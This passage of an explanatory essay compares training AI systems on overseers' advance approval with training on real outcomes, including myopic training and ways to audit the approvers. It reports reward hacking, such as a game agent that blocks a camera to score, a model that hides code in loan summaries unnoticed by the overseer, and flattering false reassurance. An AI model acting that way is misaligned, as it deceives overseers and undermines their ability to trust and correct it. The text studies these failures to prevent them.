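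In the shop, the main danger was a false statement within a single conversation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that myopic training can't prevent this, because the overseer may like the flattering answer. They would use other methods to improve the overseer's judgment. Hindsight simulation is therefore the more direct remedy for false reassurance, while myopic training more directly addresses schemes that take several steps.

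Training a model on approval given in advance also limits what it can discover. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. The reviewers who overrated AI research ideas made the opposite mistake, and a model trained on their approval would have learned to propose more such ideas.

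Understandable steps are not always easier to predict when there are thousands of them. People may be better able to predict a system's behavior if they know the one result it was trained to achieve, in which case their time is better spent defining that result carefully. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training for a result can almost always improve performance on any single measure, and that systems trained this way have usually outperformed others in the history of machine learning.

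In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using their method, myopic training, on the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They proposed it for much more capable systems or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

The risk also depends on what the model is allowed to do. A forecaster that only reads old news and states a probability has few harmful strategies available, as long as its forecasts don't influence the events it predicts. An adviser that sends emails, spends money or talks to the same user for months has many more.

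### Combining approval with outcomes

Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a compromise for an AI that advises a business. People first pick out the actions that look good after careful study. The system then uses predictions of long-term results only to choose among those that look about equally good. The outcome measure can't lead the system to choose an action people rejected, but the system can still exploit any faults they overlooked.

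Another compromise is to reward real results for a limited time and rely on approval after that. An orchard adviser might be scored on the next week's actual costs, plus the manager's judgment of the condition its plan will leave the orchard in. A plan whose benefits arrive in two months would earn no extra reward unless the manager could see its merits.

Farquhar and colleagues tested different time limits in a simple computer game. The model was supposed to push one block into a hole, where a camera would see it and end the game, but it could cheat by blocking the camera and scoring with two. Longer time limits made cheating more likely. But when the overseer's judgments were unreliable, a very short limit often left the model unable to finish the task. At a range of limits in between, it did the job without cheating.

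A third design uses outcomes to audit the approvers. Suppose two overseers each judge 200 plans in advance. Of the plans the first overseer approves, 70% succeed, compared with 40% of those they reject. For the second overseer, the figures are 56% and 54%. The developer has good reason to train the model on the first overseer's approval. To get these figures, someone must also carry out a random sample of the rejected plans, which is acceptable only for plans that are safe to try.

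The loan experiment shows how such an audit could go wrong. An overseer who missed the hidden code would approve summaries that led to more accurate decisions, and so would look better than one who spotted the code and rejected them. The audit therefore has to examine the overseers' reasons as well as their success rates. If the developer instead keeps adjusting the overseers to match the results while training the model on their approval, the model will end up being trained on outcomes.
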